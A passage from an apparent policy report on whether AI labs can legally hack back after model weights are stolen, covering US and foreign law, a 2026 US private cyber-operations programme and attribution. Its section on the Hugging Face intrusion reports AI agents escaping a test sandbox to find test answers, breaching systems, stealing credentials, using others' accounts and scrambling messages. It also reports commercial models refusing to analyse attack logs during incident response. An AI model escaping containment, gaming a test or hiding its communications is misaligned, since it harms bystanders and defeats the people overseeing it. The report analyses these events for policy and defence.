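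Cooper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no court has addressed whether the exception protects private companies working for the government. That seems too broad after *Naicom*, at least for companies that help with a search under warrant. It still seems right for contractors who carry out hacking operations themselves. Cooper and colleagues also think a court is unlikely to extend the exception to a company acting independently, and Stener's proposal does not depend on a court doing so.

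Even on Stener's reading, the lab would need more than an FBI agent's informal support. The exception covers activity that is "lawfully authorized", so the agency would itself need legal authority to enter the server, such as a warrant, before it could authorize the lab to do so. General encouragement from the White House is not enough either. In March 2026 a national cybersecurity strategy promised incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", and The Economist reported that America was telling private firms to hack back. But as DePeppe points out, a strategy document does not amend a criminal statute. The August 2026 memorandum goes further by ordering a formal programme.

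### When the server is in another country

The lab's server is abroad, so the engineer would also have to consider the criminal law of the country it is in. Cooper and colleagues name Britain, Germany and China among the countries whose hacking laws an American company could break.

If the server were in London, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply. Section 1 makes unauthorised access to programs or data an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer or its data, or with recklessness about impairing them, and its maximum is ten years. The engineer could commit both offences without leaving California, because the Act covers acts done abroad against a computer in the UK. Access is unauthorised unless the person has the right to control access or has consent from someone who does. A US official would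 not normally have that right, so an American permit would not make the access authorised.

Many other countries have similar laws because of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty whose members include the United States, Britain and Germany. It requires members to criminalise intentionally accessing a computer system "without right", as well as damaging or deleting data without right. Members must be able to prosecute these offences when they happen on their own territory, which includes attacks from abroad on computers there, according to the treaty's official commentary. Consent, self-defence or necessity may also make an act lawful under the commentary, but each country decides when they do.

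The convention doesn't give police a general right to search computers across borders either. Article 32 lets them access data stored in another member country without that country's permission if the data is public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents. Otherwise, they generally have to go through the other country's authorities. A company acting under an American agency's authority could hardly claim broader powers under the treaty.

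Germany is a useful test because its criminal code has a written right of self-defence. The code punishes gaining unauthorised access to protected data with up to three years in prison, and unlawfully deleting or altering data with up to two. The lab would have a better argument for deleting the weights there than in the United States, because German lawyers generally understand the deletion offence to protect whoever has the right to control the data, and the weights are the lab's own. It would still have to justify breaking into the server. Self-defence under section 32 applies to a present, unlawful attack, which might include a transfer still under way. But it justifies harm only to the attacker, and the server probably belongs to a hosting company. To justify harming an innocent third party, the lab would need the separate defence of necessity. A court would then weigh the competing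 interests and consider whether the lab had a less harmful way to avert the danger.

US permission doesn't bind a British or German prosecutor, because the United States can make exceptions only to its own law. Subsection (f) is even narrower, since it limits only the CFAA. A foreign government might choose not to prosecute, as a favour to an ally or because it also wanted the thief stopped. The United States might refuse to extradite an engineer who had acted on its orders, but she could still be arrested when she travelled abroad. If the lab had an office or data centre in the foreign country, a court there could order the lab to pay.

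## What does the US programme of August 2026 allow?

The programme allows vetted American companies to break into foreign criminals' computers and destroy data there, but only as contractors on operations that federal officials have approved in writing. A victim gets no right to strike back on its own. An AI lab whose weights had just been stolen could offer information and ask for help, but the approval would probably come too late to save them.

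### From failed bills to a presidential order

The 2017 and 2019 bills to amend the CFAA were versions of Representative Tom Graves's Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. The act would have given victims a defence to criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or watch how the attacker worked. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and other people could still have sued them. The defence would not have covered destroying somebody else's data. In the invented case, the security engineer might have had a defence for deleting the lab's own file, though probably not if the server was a hijacked machine with an innocent owner.

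By 2025 some members of Congress preferred an older model, the letter of marque, a government commission that allowed privateers to seize foreign ships. *Could There Be "Modern Pirates" In The U.S?* (Losey, 2026) analyses the Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president issue such letters against drug cartels. A separate House bill would have applied the idea to cybercriminals, and an essay from Aspen Digital argued against it in December 2025.

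The White House was already drafting its own plan. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that an executive order might give companies a role and more legal protection, but that legislation might also be necessary. The national cybersecurity strategy of March 2026 promised companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks but did not explain what they would be allowed to do.

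Officials that month denied the obvious reading, that companies would carry out cyberattacks. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. He wanted them to share what they saw so that the government could respond. Thomas Lind, an adviser in his office, ruled out both hacking back and letters of marque, The Record reported.

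Five months later the president signed the memorandum. Lind's denial is easier to reconcile with it than Cairncross's, because a company in the programme cannot choose its own targets as a privateer could. It is hard to see how Cairncross's denial is compatible with the memorandum.

### How an operation gets approved

The memorandum puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, a federal hub for fighting transnational crime that dates from a January 2025 order on immigration. Two executive directors run it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

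Companies may carry out both surveillance and effects operations, so officials could approve searching the rented server for the stolen file or deleting the file. During surveillance, a company may also briefly disrupt the system if that is necessary to get in or stay hidden, provided it doesn't intend to affect the system's usability.

To join, a company needs a contract with one of the two departments. The White House requires minimum standards for technical skill, secure premises, staff vetting and "proven performance of cyber operations", and the government must reassess each company at least once a year. Under the memorandum, the departments can also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract. Cybersecurity Dive and Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* both wrongly describe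 the bond as compulsory.

A participating company can collect information about threats from other businesses, under commercial agreements that it must disclose, and from federal, state and local agencies. It then turns this into a proposal, which the memorandum calls a package. Before the directors decide, officials have to check for conflicts with other law enforcement agencies, the military, the intelligence agencies and the State and Treasury Departments. One purpose is to prevent a contractor from damaging a server that an American spy agency is secretly monitoring. Gary Corn, a former lawyer at US Cyber Command, told Cybersecurity Dive that avoiding such conflicts has always been difficult even within the government and would become "exponentially more challenging" with companies involved.

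The directors must review every package and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum's public text doesn't ban such operations outright or name anyone else who could approve them. Tom's Hardware reports that the authority to approve them is set out in a classified annex. This may be right, but the public text doesn't confirm it, and mentions the annex only in connection with the programme's workflow and the rules for choosing targets.

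A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop at once, limit what it keeps of any information it should not have, and notify the National Coordination Center. The memorandum's three examples of exceeding approval are hitting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system anywhere that a US person controls. A "US person" can be an American corporation as well as a citizen. If officials know beforehand that an operation will involve a US person, they must have any required court order before they approve it.

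Company staff might not do the hacking themselves. ComplexDiscovery points out that the memorandum authorises companies to conduct operations, but that the clause giving the directors their powers refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments". This could mean either that companies attack under official supervision, or that they build tools and propose targets while government employees carry out the attack. The first reading seems stronger, because the memorandum defines a participating company as one that will have authority to conduct operations. But a company that never touches a foreign system runs much less legal risk, so a prospective participant would want the contract to specify who carries out the operations.

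### Who counts as a target

A target must be a foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, a US person or US interests. The memorandum excludes groups that belong to a foreign state's institutions or that a foreign state "wholly" directs. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

Most gangs that a government merely tolerates are therefore eligible targets. For example, a Russian ransomware gang might pay local officials to leave it alone and occasionally do them a favour. It would still be eligible because it chooses most of its own victims, so the government doesn't wholly direct it. A group that spent most of its time on government work could also qualify if it stole for itself as well.

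Such arrangements exist in Russia. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting the criminals who breached Yahoo (Defense One, *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, 2026). One of the hackers also broke into accounts for his own profit. The US Treasury has said that the alleged leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, worked for the FSB while the group kept stealing money.

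The presumption also means that the less officials know about a group's sponsors, the more easily they can classify it as a target. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the exact relationship between hackers and the Russian government is "often impossible" to determine. He still saw an advantage in the rule, because Moscow would have to either let the gang take the damage or admit to a connection. That works only if the target is a gang. If the company hits Russian intelligence officers by mistake, it has attacked a foreign state, which risks escalation.

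Officials may reject an eligible target. The rules for choosing targets must take account of other US government interests, which could include diplomacy. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, expected sensitive talks with Russia to affect decisions, according to Defense One. The Pentagon briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia in 2025 during negotiations over Ukraine.

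The memorandum doesn't define "cyber-enabled crime", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Exploring the Presidential Memorandum on Combating Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) advertised a debate among the institute's experts on what the term may cover. The official fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), concentrates on ransomware, phishing, financial fraud, sextortion and impersonation scams, and cites consumer losses of more than $20.8 billion in 2025. It doesn't list theft of trade secrets, but Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) includes economic espionage among its common examples. Breaking into a lab's computers to copy its weights is a crime under the CFAA, so a broader reading that includes such theft seems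 natural. It is unclear whether officials would give it priority over fraud against pensioners.

### What companies do not get

The programme gives companies no new statutory immunity, because a president cannot amend the CFAA by memorandum. The White House describes the operations as part of lawful federal law enforcement, in wording close to the CFAA's exception for government agencies. A participating company would therefore depend on a court accepting that the exception covers contractors.

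Law firms disagree about how much protection this provides. *License To Hack?*, a Mondaq alert for business clients, says that participants can legally do things the CFAA used to prohibit, and that the memorandum "purports to provide" immunity from federal prosecution. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* says that companies receive no new legal authorities or protections. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) also doubt the protection in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

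The more cautious view fits the text better. The memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a defendant could not rely on it as a promise of immunity. In practice, the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for following instructions that one of its own officials signed. The risk is greater for a company that exceeded those instructions, or whose staff thought an informal conversation had widened them.

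The programme does not shield contractors from civil suits either. If a contractor wiped a server and destroyed the files of ten other customers, those customers could try to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* raises this problem because criminals often work through innocent people's systems. American courts sometimes protect contractors who followed the government's lawful instructions, a principle that goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940). But in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Court refused that protection to a contractor accused of breaking both federal law and the government's instructions. It is also unclear who would bear the blame if a contractor followed an approved plan and the government's intelligence was wrong.

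The government could agree to cover a contractor's losses, but only within limits. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies generally cannot sign open-ended promises that might commit money Congress has not authorised. They may cover some "unusually hazardous" risks, usually in work such as nuclear energy or weapons. The federal contracting rules don't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes hacking. The $1 million bond wouldn't be a substitute, because it penalises a breach of contract and the memorandum does not reserve the money for people whose systems the company damages.

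*License To Hack?* warns that taking part could also reveal a company's own tools and the names of its staff in court. If prosecutors later charged a member of the gang, the defence might demand to know how the contractor obtained its evidence.

American approval offers no protection from foreign criminal law. The memorandum requires officials to respect the international obligations of the United States, but it doesn't require the consent of the country where the server is. Jake Williams, a security researcher, warned that other countries might treat Americans who take part as "non-uniformed combatants" when they travel, Tom's Hardware reported, though this is not a settled legal position. Corn told Cybersecurity Dive that under international law the United States would be responsible for a contractor's actions, even if the contractor had broken the programme's rules.

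### Where the programme stands

The operating procedures were due on 11 October 2026, 60 days after the memorandum. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect companies.

As of 5 December, officials had not published the procedures, named a participating company or announced an operation. They might have finished the procedures, chosen companies or begun operations in secret, since much of the programme is classified and the memorandum doesn't require them to publish anything. But the directors can approve only operations that comply with the procedures, so the hacking cannot lawfully have begun if the procedures are unfinished.

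The people in charge of cyber policy have since changed. In September, Cairncross defended the programme, arguing that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). In November, the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). On 25 November, it announced that its cyber teams would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). The Homeland Security Council is one of the bodies responsible for the procedures, so the move could speed them up or delay them while the teams reorganise.

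Funding may be a further obstacle, because the memorandum makes the programme depend on money from Congress, which Democrats will control from January. Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in 2025, but officials have not said whether the programme can use it. The two directors must send the White House a first report by 8 February 2027.

### Five thefts of the same file

The table shows how the public text would apply to five possible thieves, each of whom has copied the lab's weights to the rented server abroad. It assumes that officials know who the thief is, though they probably wouldn't know on the night of the theft.

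| Thief | Eligible target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ransomware gang | Yes | It is a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime, and its government's tolerance doesn't exclude it. |
| State intelligence unit | No | It is part of a foreign government. |
| Hacking contractor with unclear state ties | Probably | Officials presume that it is independent, and some work for a government doesn't change that. |
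| Foreign rival firm | Possibly | The text seems to cover a private company that breaks into a lab, but the programme's stated aim is to fight organised crime. |
| US insider | No | An American employee acting alone is neither foreign nor a group. |

The gang probably doesn't own the server it uses. The memorandum limits operations to criminal groups but defines surveillance as entering a system without permission from its "owner or operator", so it seems to allow a company to enter a machine that a gang is only using. This may not apply if the gang rented the server from an American cloud company, for example in a Frankfurt data centre. A US person arguably controls that machine, so a contractor who discovered this during an operation would have to stop. The FBI could approach the cloud company instead.

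If the thief is a state intelligence unit, the result depends on when officials identify it. If they know only that a foreign group has the file, they must presume that the group is independent of any state, so they could approve an attack on a spy agency. An internet address alone isn't enough, because they still need evidence that a foreign criminal group is behind it. Once clear intelligence points to a state, the lab can't use the programme. A thief able to defeat a leading lab's security is quite likely to be a state service, so the programme rules out action against the thief that a lab has most reason to fear.

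The word "wholly" matters most when the thief is a contractor. In 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly hacked some victims on orders from state agencies and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell what it found. If such a company stole model weights without an order and then looked for a buyer, it would seem to be an eligible target. If an intelligence agency had ordered the theft, the text would still appear to allow an attack, because the test applies to the group as a whole, not to the individual operation. But officials might well refuse to approve the attack, since a foreign government would by then have an interest in the stolen file.

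Targeting a rival firm would be politically awkward in a different way, because the firm has offices, customers and perhaps a stock market listing, and its government would probably object to American contractors deleting files from its servers. Partial state ownership would also make the legal test harder to apply, since a company can belong to a state without being an institutional part of its government. Distillation is a weaker basis for an operation than a break-in. A rival that trains on the answers of a model it has paid to use may be breaking the terms of service without committing a crime, though using false identities or stolen accounts would strengthen the case against it.

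If the thief is an American insider, the FBI can use ordinary warrants. The programme might apply if the insider sold the file to a foreign gang, because the gang's copy could then be a target. A contractor who mistakenly entered a server that only the insider controlled would have to stop.

### Could an AI lab act in time?

An AI lab could apply to become a participating company. A lab that spends billions of dollars on training could easily afford the bond, but it might find it harder to show a record of successful cyber operations. As a member, it would still have to go through the approval process when it was the victim. Membership would also make it a contractor in attacks on criminals who had never targeted it, and some of them might retaliate.

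The easier route is for the lab to give what it knows to a company already in the programme. That company would write the proposal, and the two directors would consult the other agencies and reply in writing. The public text sets no time limit for a decision and describes no emergency procedure, although it requires the National Coordination Center to automate parts of the process where it can. Daniel told Defense One that he knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and company operations in near real time.

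In the invented case, the transfer will finish in about 93 minutes. Mondaq's *Declassified* reports that the FBI promises in its strategy to provide specialised staff within hours of a significant incident, and the FBI doesn't need another department to sign a contractor's plan first. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that some attackers have gone from choosing a victim to holding privileged access in under three hours.

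Suppose approval took one day, which would be very quick for a decision involving so many agencies. Even with the careless thief assumed earlier, who copies the file onward at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the chance that the server still held the only stolen copy would be about 9%. After three days it would be less than 0.1%. Since the contractor must also target the right machine and delete every copy on it, the chance of undoing the theft would be lower still.

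Officials could shorten the wait by approving an operation in advance against a gang they were already watching. If the gang then stole the weights, a contractor might be able to enter its systems almost immediately. But every approval has limits, and it may not cover a server the gang has only just rented.

The programme could be more useful to the lab in the following weeks. A contractor with access to a gang's systems might learn where the file had gone, whether anyone had bought it and which copies the government could seize or delete together. The lab would have to accept that the contractor might see its weights. Cybersecurity Dive notes that nobody has explained what a participating company should do if it finds an American business's stolen data. Google, which develops its own AI models, said in 2025 that it was preparing to take part in disruptive action against cybercriminals. If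 Google joined the programme, its staff could see a competitor's stolen model, so the lab would want the procedures to specify who may open the file and who must delete it afterwards.

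## Whom would a counterattack hit?

A counterattack launched in the first hours after a theft would probably hit somebody other than the thief. The machine that the victim can see usually belongs to a hosting company, one of its customers or an earlier victim. Investigators often find out who was behind an intrusion, but this can take days to years. In July 2026 Hugging Face shut out an intruder, but it only learned that the attack had come from OpenAI when OpenAI contacted it a week later.

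### From the machine to the sponsor

The Hoover Institution's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person pressing the keys and to the party ultimately responsible. For stolen weights, it helps to add the organisation the person works for, because a hacking crew may be separate from the government that pays it.

The lab can quickly find the machine that received the data. Its network records show the machine's address, and public registers show which hosting company holds that address. A thief can't easily fake the address, because the file has to arrive somewhere the thief can reach. Forged addresses are more common in floods of junk traffic, where the attacker doesn't need a reply. In the invented case, the lab has identified only the address and the hosting company so far.

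To find the operator, investigators need records that the lab doesn't have. The hosting company should know which account rented the server, how the account holder paid and which IP address they logged in from. That address often belongs to another intermediary machine, so investigators have to approach a second provider, perhaps in another country with its own legal procedure, and then a third. Payments can help too. Many cryptocurrencies record transactions on a public ledger, so police can sometimes trace the money to an exchange that checked its customer's passport. Thieves use stolen cards and false names to protect themselves, but they also make mistakes, such as reusing a nickname or logging in once from home.

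Investigators usually link the operator to an organisation by comparing the intrusion with earlier ones. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* uses the Diamond Model, which records the attacker, tools, infrastructure and victim, to find patterns that recur across all four. The security company warns that a single matching clue is not enough to attribute an attack, because anyone can reuse servers, buy malware or copy another group's bait emails.

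Intruders' habits are stronger evidence of who they are when investigators see them repeatedly. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced a long series of thefts to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It had watched the intruders connect to their attack servers 1,905 times, and in more than 97% of cases they used IP addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. One such connection would have proved very little, but Mandiant had evidence from 141 victims, going back to 2006.

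The sponsor is the hardest to identify from technical evidence, because an order or a payment rarely leaves a trace on the victim's network. Informants and intercepted messages matter most here, and few companies have either. The think tank ORF America notes that states can add their own intelligence sources to a forensic investigation. Even an operator who confesses may not know who is paying if the orders came through a middleman.

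An attacker can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried a technical fingerprint copied from the tools of a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the fingerprint didn't match the rest of the program. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. A company that struck back at North Korea in the first week would have done so on what looked like good evidence.

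In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff calls attribution tedious but argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed a lot of the significant activity. Some cases are fairly quick. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the attack came to light. That is fast enough for sanctions or an indictment, but too slow for a company to delete a stolen file before the thief copies it elsewhere.

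DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* suggests treating attribution as a matter of degree. Its scale ranges from observations of malware, servers and logs to identification of the party responsible. The security engineer's plan needs evidence that identifies the responsible party, but she has only a few minutes of logs.

### How much a match proves

Suppose the lab has a list of ten groups that might have stolen its weights and considers each equally likely. An analyst compares the malware and working hours with those of one group, which we can call group A, and they match. If group A is guilty, the evidence would match 90% of the time. If it is innocent, the evidence would still match 5% of the time, because groups share tools and time zones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that group A is guilty:

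(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

In 1,000 such investigations, group A would be guilty in 100, and the evidence would match it in 90 of those. It would be innocent in the other 900, and the evidence would match it in 45. So 45 of the 135 matches, or one in three, would point to an innocent group. A match therefore gives about 67% certainty, not the 95% that a 5% false match rate might suggest, because group A is innocent nine times as often as it is guilty.

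The analyst can improve this estimate by also comparing the evidence with the other nine groups. If it fits none of them, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that group A is guilty rises to 95%. A second, independent clue of the same strength against group A would raise the original 67% to about 97%. But two clues from the same piece of malware are not independent, since whoever forged one could have forged both.

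If somebody is trying to frame group A, the evidence might match it 20% of the time even when it is innocent, and a match then makes it only 33% likely to be guilty, down from 67%. The thief may also be missing from the list. A 20% chance of that, without any framing, lowers the chance that group A is guilty after a match from 67% to 61%.

A 67% chance that the lab has named the right group is enough for deciding which logs to examine next, or for blocking an address that the lab has no other reason to contact, but it is a poor basis for wrecking someone's computer. If half of the servers a guilty group uses also serve somebody else, such as the owner of a hijacked machine, a destructive strike would have only a one in three chance of hitting the thief and nobody else.

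### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face didn't know this when it found them, and saw only an attack on the part of its system that processes user-uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset had made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code. From there, the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

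According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI tools that sort through security alerts detected the compromise by connecting several signals. The warning could have come sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later account, says that several security tools produced alerts during the attack but the company's systems did not raise their priority as they should have. The agents entered production on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

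The investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They first gave the logs to commercial AI models run by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that a company can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account getting flagged during an incident.

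Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. The model helped investigators decode messages that the agents had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding revealed. Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

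The company acted quickly, but it did not know who was responsible. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it had reported the incident to the police. It thought the agents might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or on an unrestricted model that anyone could download, but neither was right. In an interview published on 20 July, Delangue still assumed that there were "initiating humans" who had not yet stepped in.

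The agents had also left misleading evidence by accident. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes on the website of the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its staff could not tell the test's scattered code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. An investigator who mistook that code for a real rootkit might have gone looking for a criminal gang.

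OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity in their own network, but they had not yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

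Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. These matches connected the two cases, and OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

Hugging Face therefore had evidence of its own that correctly pointed to OpenAI. But the server's name alone was also consistent with a criminal having broken into OpenAI and used its server as an intermediary. Telling the two explanations apart required logs from both companies. A criminal gang would not have shared its logs, so identifying one could take longer than the seven days between shutting the agents out and identifying OpenAI.

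The usual steps of attribution also fit this case badly because, although a machine and an organisation were involved, no person was at the keyboard and nobody had ordered the theft.

### What a strike would have hit

The most obvious outside target was a sandbox, a closed-off space for running code, that the agents had taken over on 9 July and used as their base. It ran on a computer owned by Modal, a cloud company in New York. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the sandbox was part of a customer's application, which let anyone on the internet run code without a password. The agents stayed inside that customer's space and did not affect any other customer's work. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this account to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*.

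The customer's identity is still not public. The application used the name of CyberGym, a set of security tests, so an investigator could have blamed the researchers who maintain such tests. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account to make clear that an unknown third party had set up the application (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models entered four accounts belonging to other people, each on a different outside service, using login details already exposed on the internet. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only looked at the contents of the other two. They also found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, so some of their activity could look like that of ordinary customers.

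The table lists the trails that Hugging Face might have followed and what was at the end of each.

| Trail | Whose it was | What a destructive strike would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at Modal | An unidentified customer | Broken the customer's application and erased the agents' logs |
| Outside storage account | A user whose login details had leaked | Deleted that user's files, together with evidence |
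| Services for sharing text and inspecting web traffic | Their operators and the public | Interrupted a public service that the agents could replace with another |
| Public datasets used to pass on commands | Hugging Face itself | Damaged the victim's own site |
| OpenAI's server | OpenAI | Damaged a company that did not yet know it was the source |

A strike on the sandbox might have interrupted the attack, since the agents ran most of it from there. But they had other routes, including more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service for inspecting web traffic. Hugging Face stopped them by cutting off their access to its network, which it could do without knowing who they were.

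Wiping the sandbox would also have destroyed the best evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on that machine. Without those logs, the company would have known far less about what the agents had taken.

Hugging Face wrote that it retrieved those logs during a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. The company did not explain in that summary whether it entered the sandbox or received the logs from somebody with the right to hand them over. If Modal or its customer supplied them, this was an ordinary request for help. If Hugging Face entered the sandbox on its own, the case is closer to hacking back, though the company might still have had a defence because the owner had set up the application to run anybody's code.

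Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company. The same accident could have caused one if Hugging Face had wrongly believed this was the case and attacked a Chinese server. Retaliating against the wrong country is a particular danger with AI agents, which raise further problems when they carry out the counterattack themselves.

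### Bystanders on the same machine

A rented server is often one of many virtual machines that a hosting company runs on the same physical computer for different customers, and several websites can share a single internet address. If the security engineer in the invented case enters the right virtual machine and deletes one file, the other customers should not be affected. But flooding the address with traffic can fill the connection they all use, so a hospital's appointment system or a shop's payment page may stop working too.

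Attacking a hijacked machine is more dangerous, because the bystander's files are on the same disk as the thief's. A small clinic's old server, for example, might store patient records while also relaying stolen data. Erasing that disk would hurt the clinic far more than the thief, who can move to another hijacked machine. Even a restart could interrupt something that a patient depends on.

The engineer should be especially wary of the out-of-date software that made her think she could get in, because it would have made the server just as easy for the thief to break into. A neglected machine with a known weakness is perhaps more likely to have been hijacked, so the servers that are easiest to hack back into may include a good share of those with innocent owners.

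Attackers sometimes hit the wrong target themselves. In September 2020, ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, shut down much of Düsseldorf University Hospital. The ransom note was addressed to the university, which appears to have been the intended victim. The criminals handed over the key after the police told them they had hit a hospital, but it still took weeks to restore normal service. A company that hacks back with poor information about its target could do similar damage before it learns of its mistake.

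Supporters of hacking back can fairly reply that these dangers depend on the method. Looking around a server endangers bystanders less than deleting a file, which endangers them less than flooding the connection. But looking still exposes other people's data to a stranger, who may find patient records before she finds any weights. She also can't know what a change will break until she learns what the machine does, and she has little time to find out.

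### When the police are already there

Investigators may be watching a server that criminals use. In July 2022, the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and stayed for about six months. It copied the keys that unlock victims' files and gave them to more than 300 organisations under attack, then seized the gang's servers in January 2023. If a victim had wiped one of those servers while the FBI was inside the network, the gang might have moved to new ones and the FBI could have lost access to the keys.

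A counterattack could hit a government's intelligence operation. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the US military had dismantled an online forum two years earlier because extremists were using it to plan attacks. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to gather intelligence. The military's operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The military and the CIA had discussed the forum beforehand, whereas a private company would not know that it was an intelligence operation.

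The August 2026 memorandum requires officials to look for such conflicts before a contractor acts. A lab acting alone has no comparable check, because police and intelligence agencies don't publish lists of the servers they are watching. Calling the FBI first would help, but the FBI may not know what foreign agencies are doing and may be unable to share what it does know.

Even a careful login can damage a criminal case. When the engineer logs in, she changes the server's records and adds her own traces. Police watching the server will see a new intruder and may spend time tracking her down. If the thief goes on trial, a defence lawyer could suggest that the lab planted or altered the evidence, and the lab would have to prove that it had only looked. A copy of the disk from the hosting company is much easier to defend in court.

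### What large firms can see

Supporters of a larger role for companies argue that some companies see more of the internet than governments do. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run email services, operating systems and data centres that attackers both use and target. These companies may see the same server contact hundreds of customers in a day, while a single victim sees one connection. Egloff notes that states have become better at attribution, often in collaboration with private companies.

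A company's wide view of network traffic helps most with finding machines and linking them to each other. It can also help find the operator if the operator uses the company's own services, since the company then has the login and payment records. Companies that have followed a group for years can sometimes identify the organisation as well, as Mandiant did. Companies can say much less about the sponsor, because network traffic doesn't reveal who gave an order in a private meeting.

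Private investigators also have their own interests. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper on how analysts describe hacking groups, observes that analysts' findings vary with what their team can see, its position and its incentives. It criticizes the industry's obsession with attribution, which it says is partly driven by customers intent on blaming someone. An AI lab whose weights were stolen would be one of those customers, and would probably find it less embarrassing to blame a foreign intelligence service than a contractor who failed to protect a password.

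Being a leading AI developer doesn't give a lab this kind of view either. OpenAI had the best records of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had come from its own network, but it still took days to recognise them. A cloud company that finds the thief's server in its own data centre is in a much better position, because it can suspend the account, preserve the disk and call the police without breaking into anything. If the server is in a competitor's data centre, the company usually has to ask the competitor for help, just as the lab would.

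## What happened when companies did strike back?

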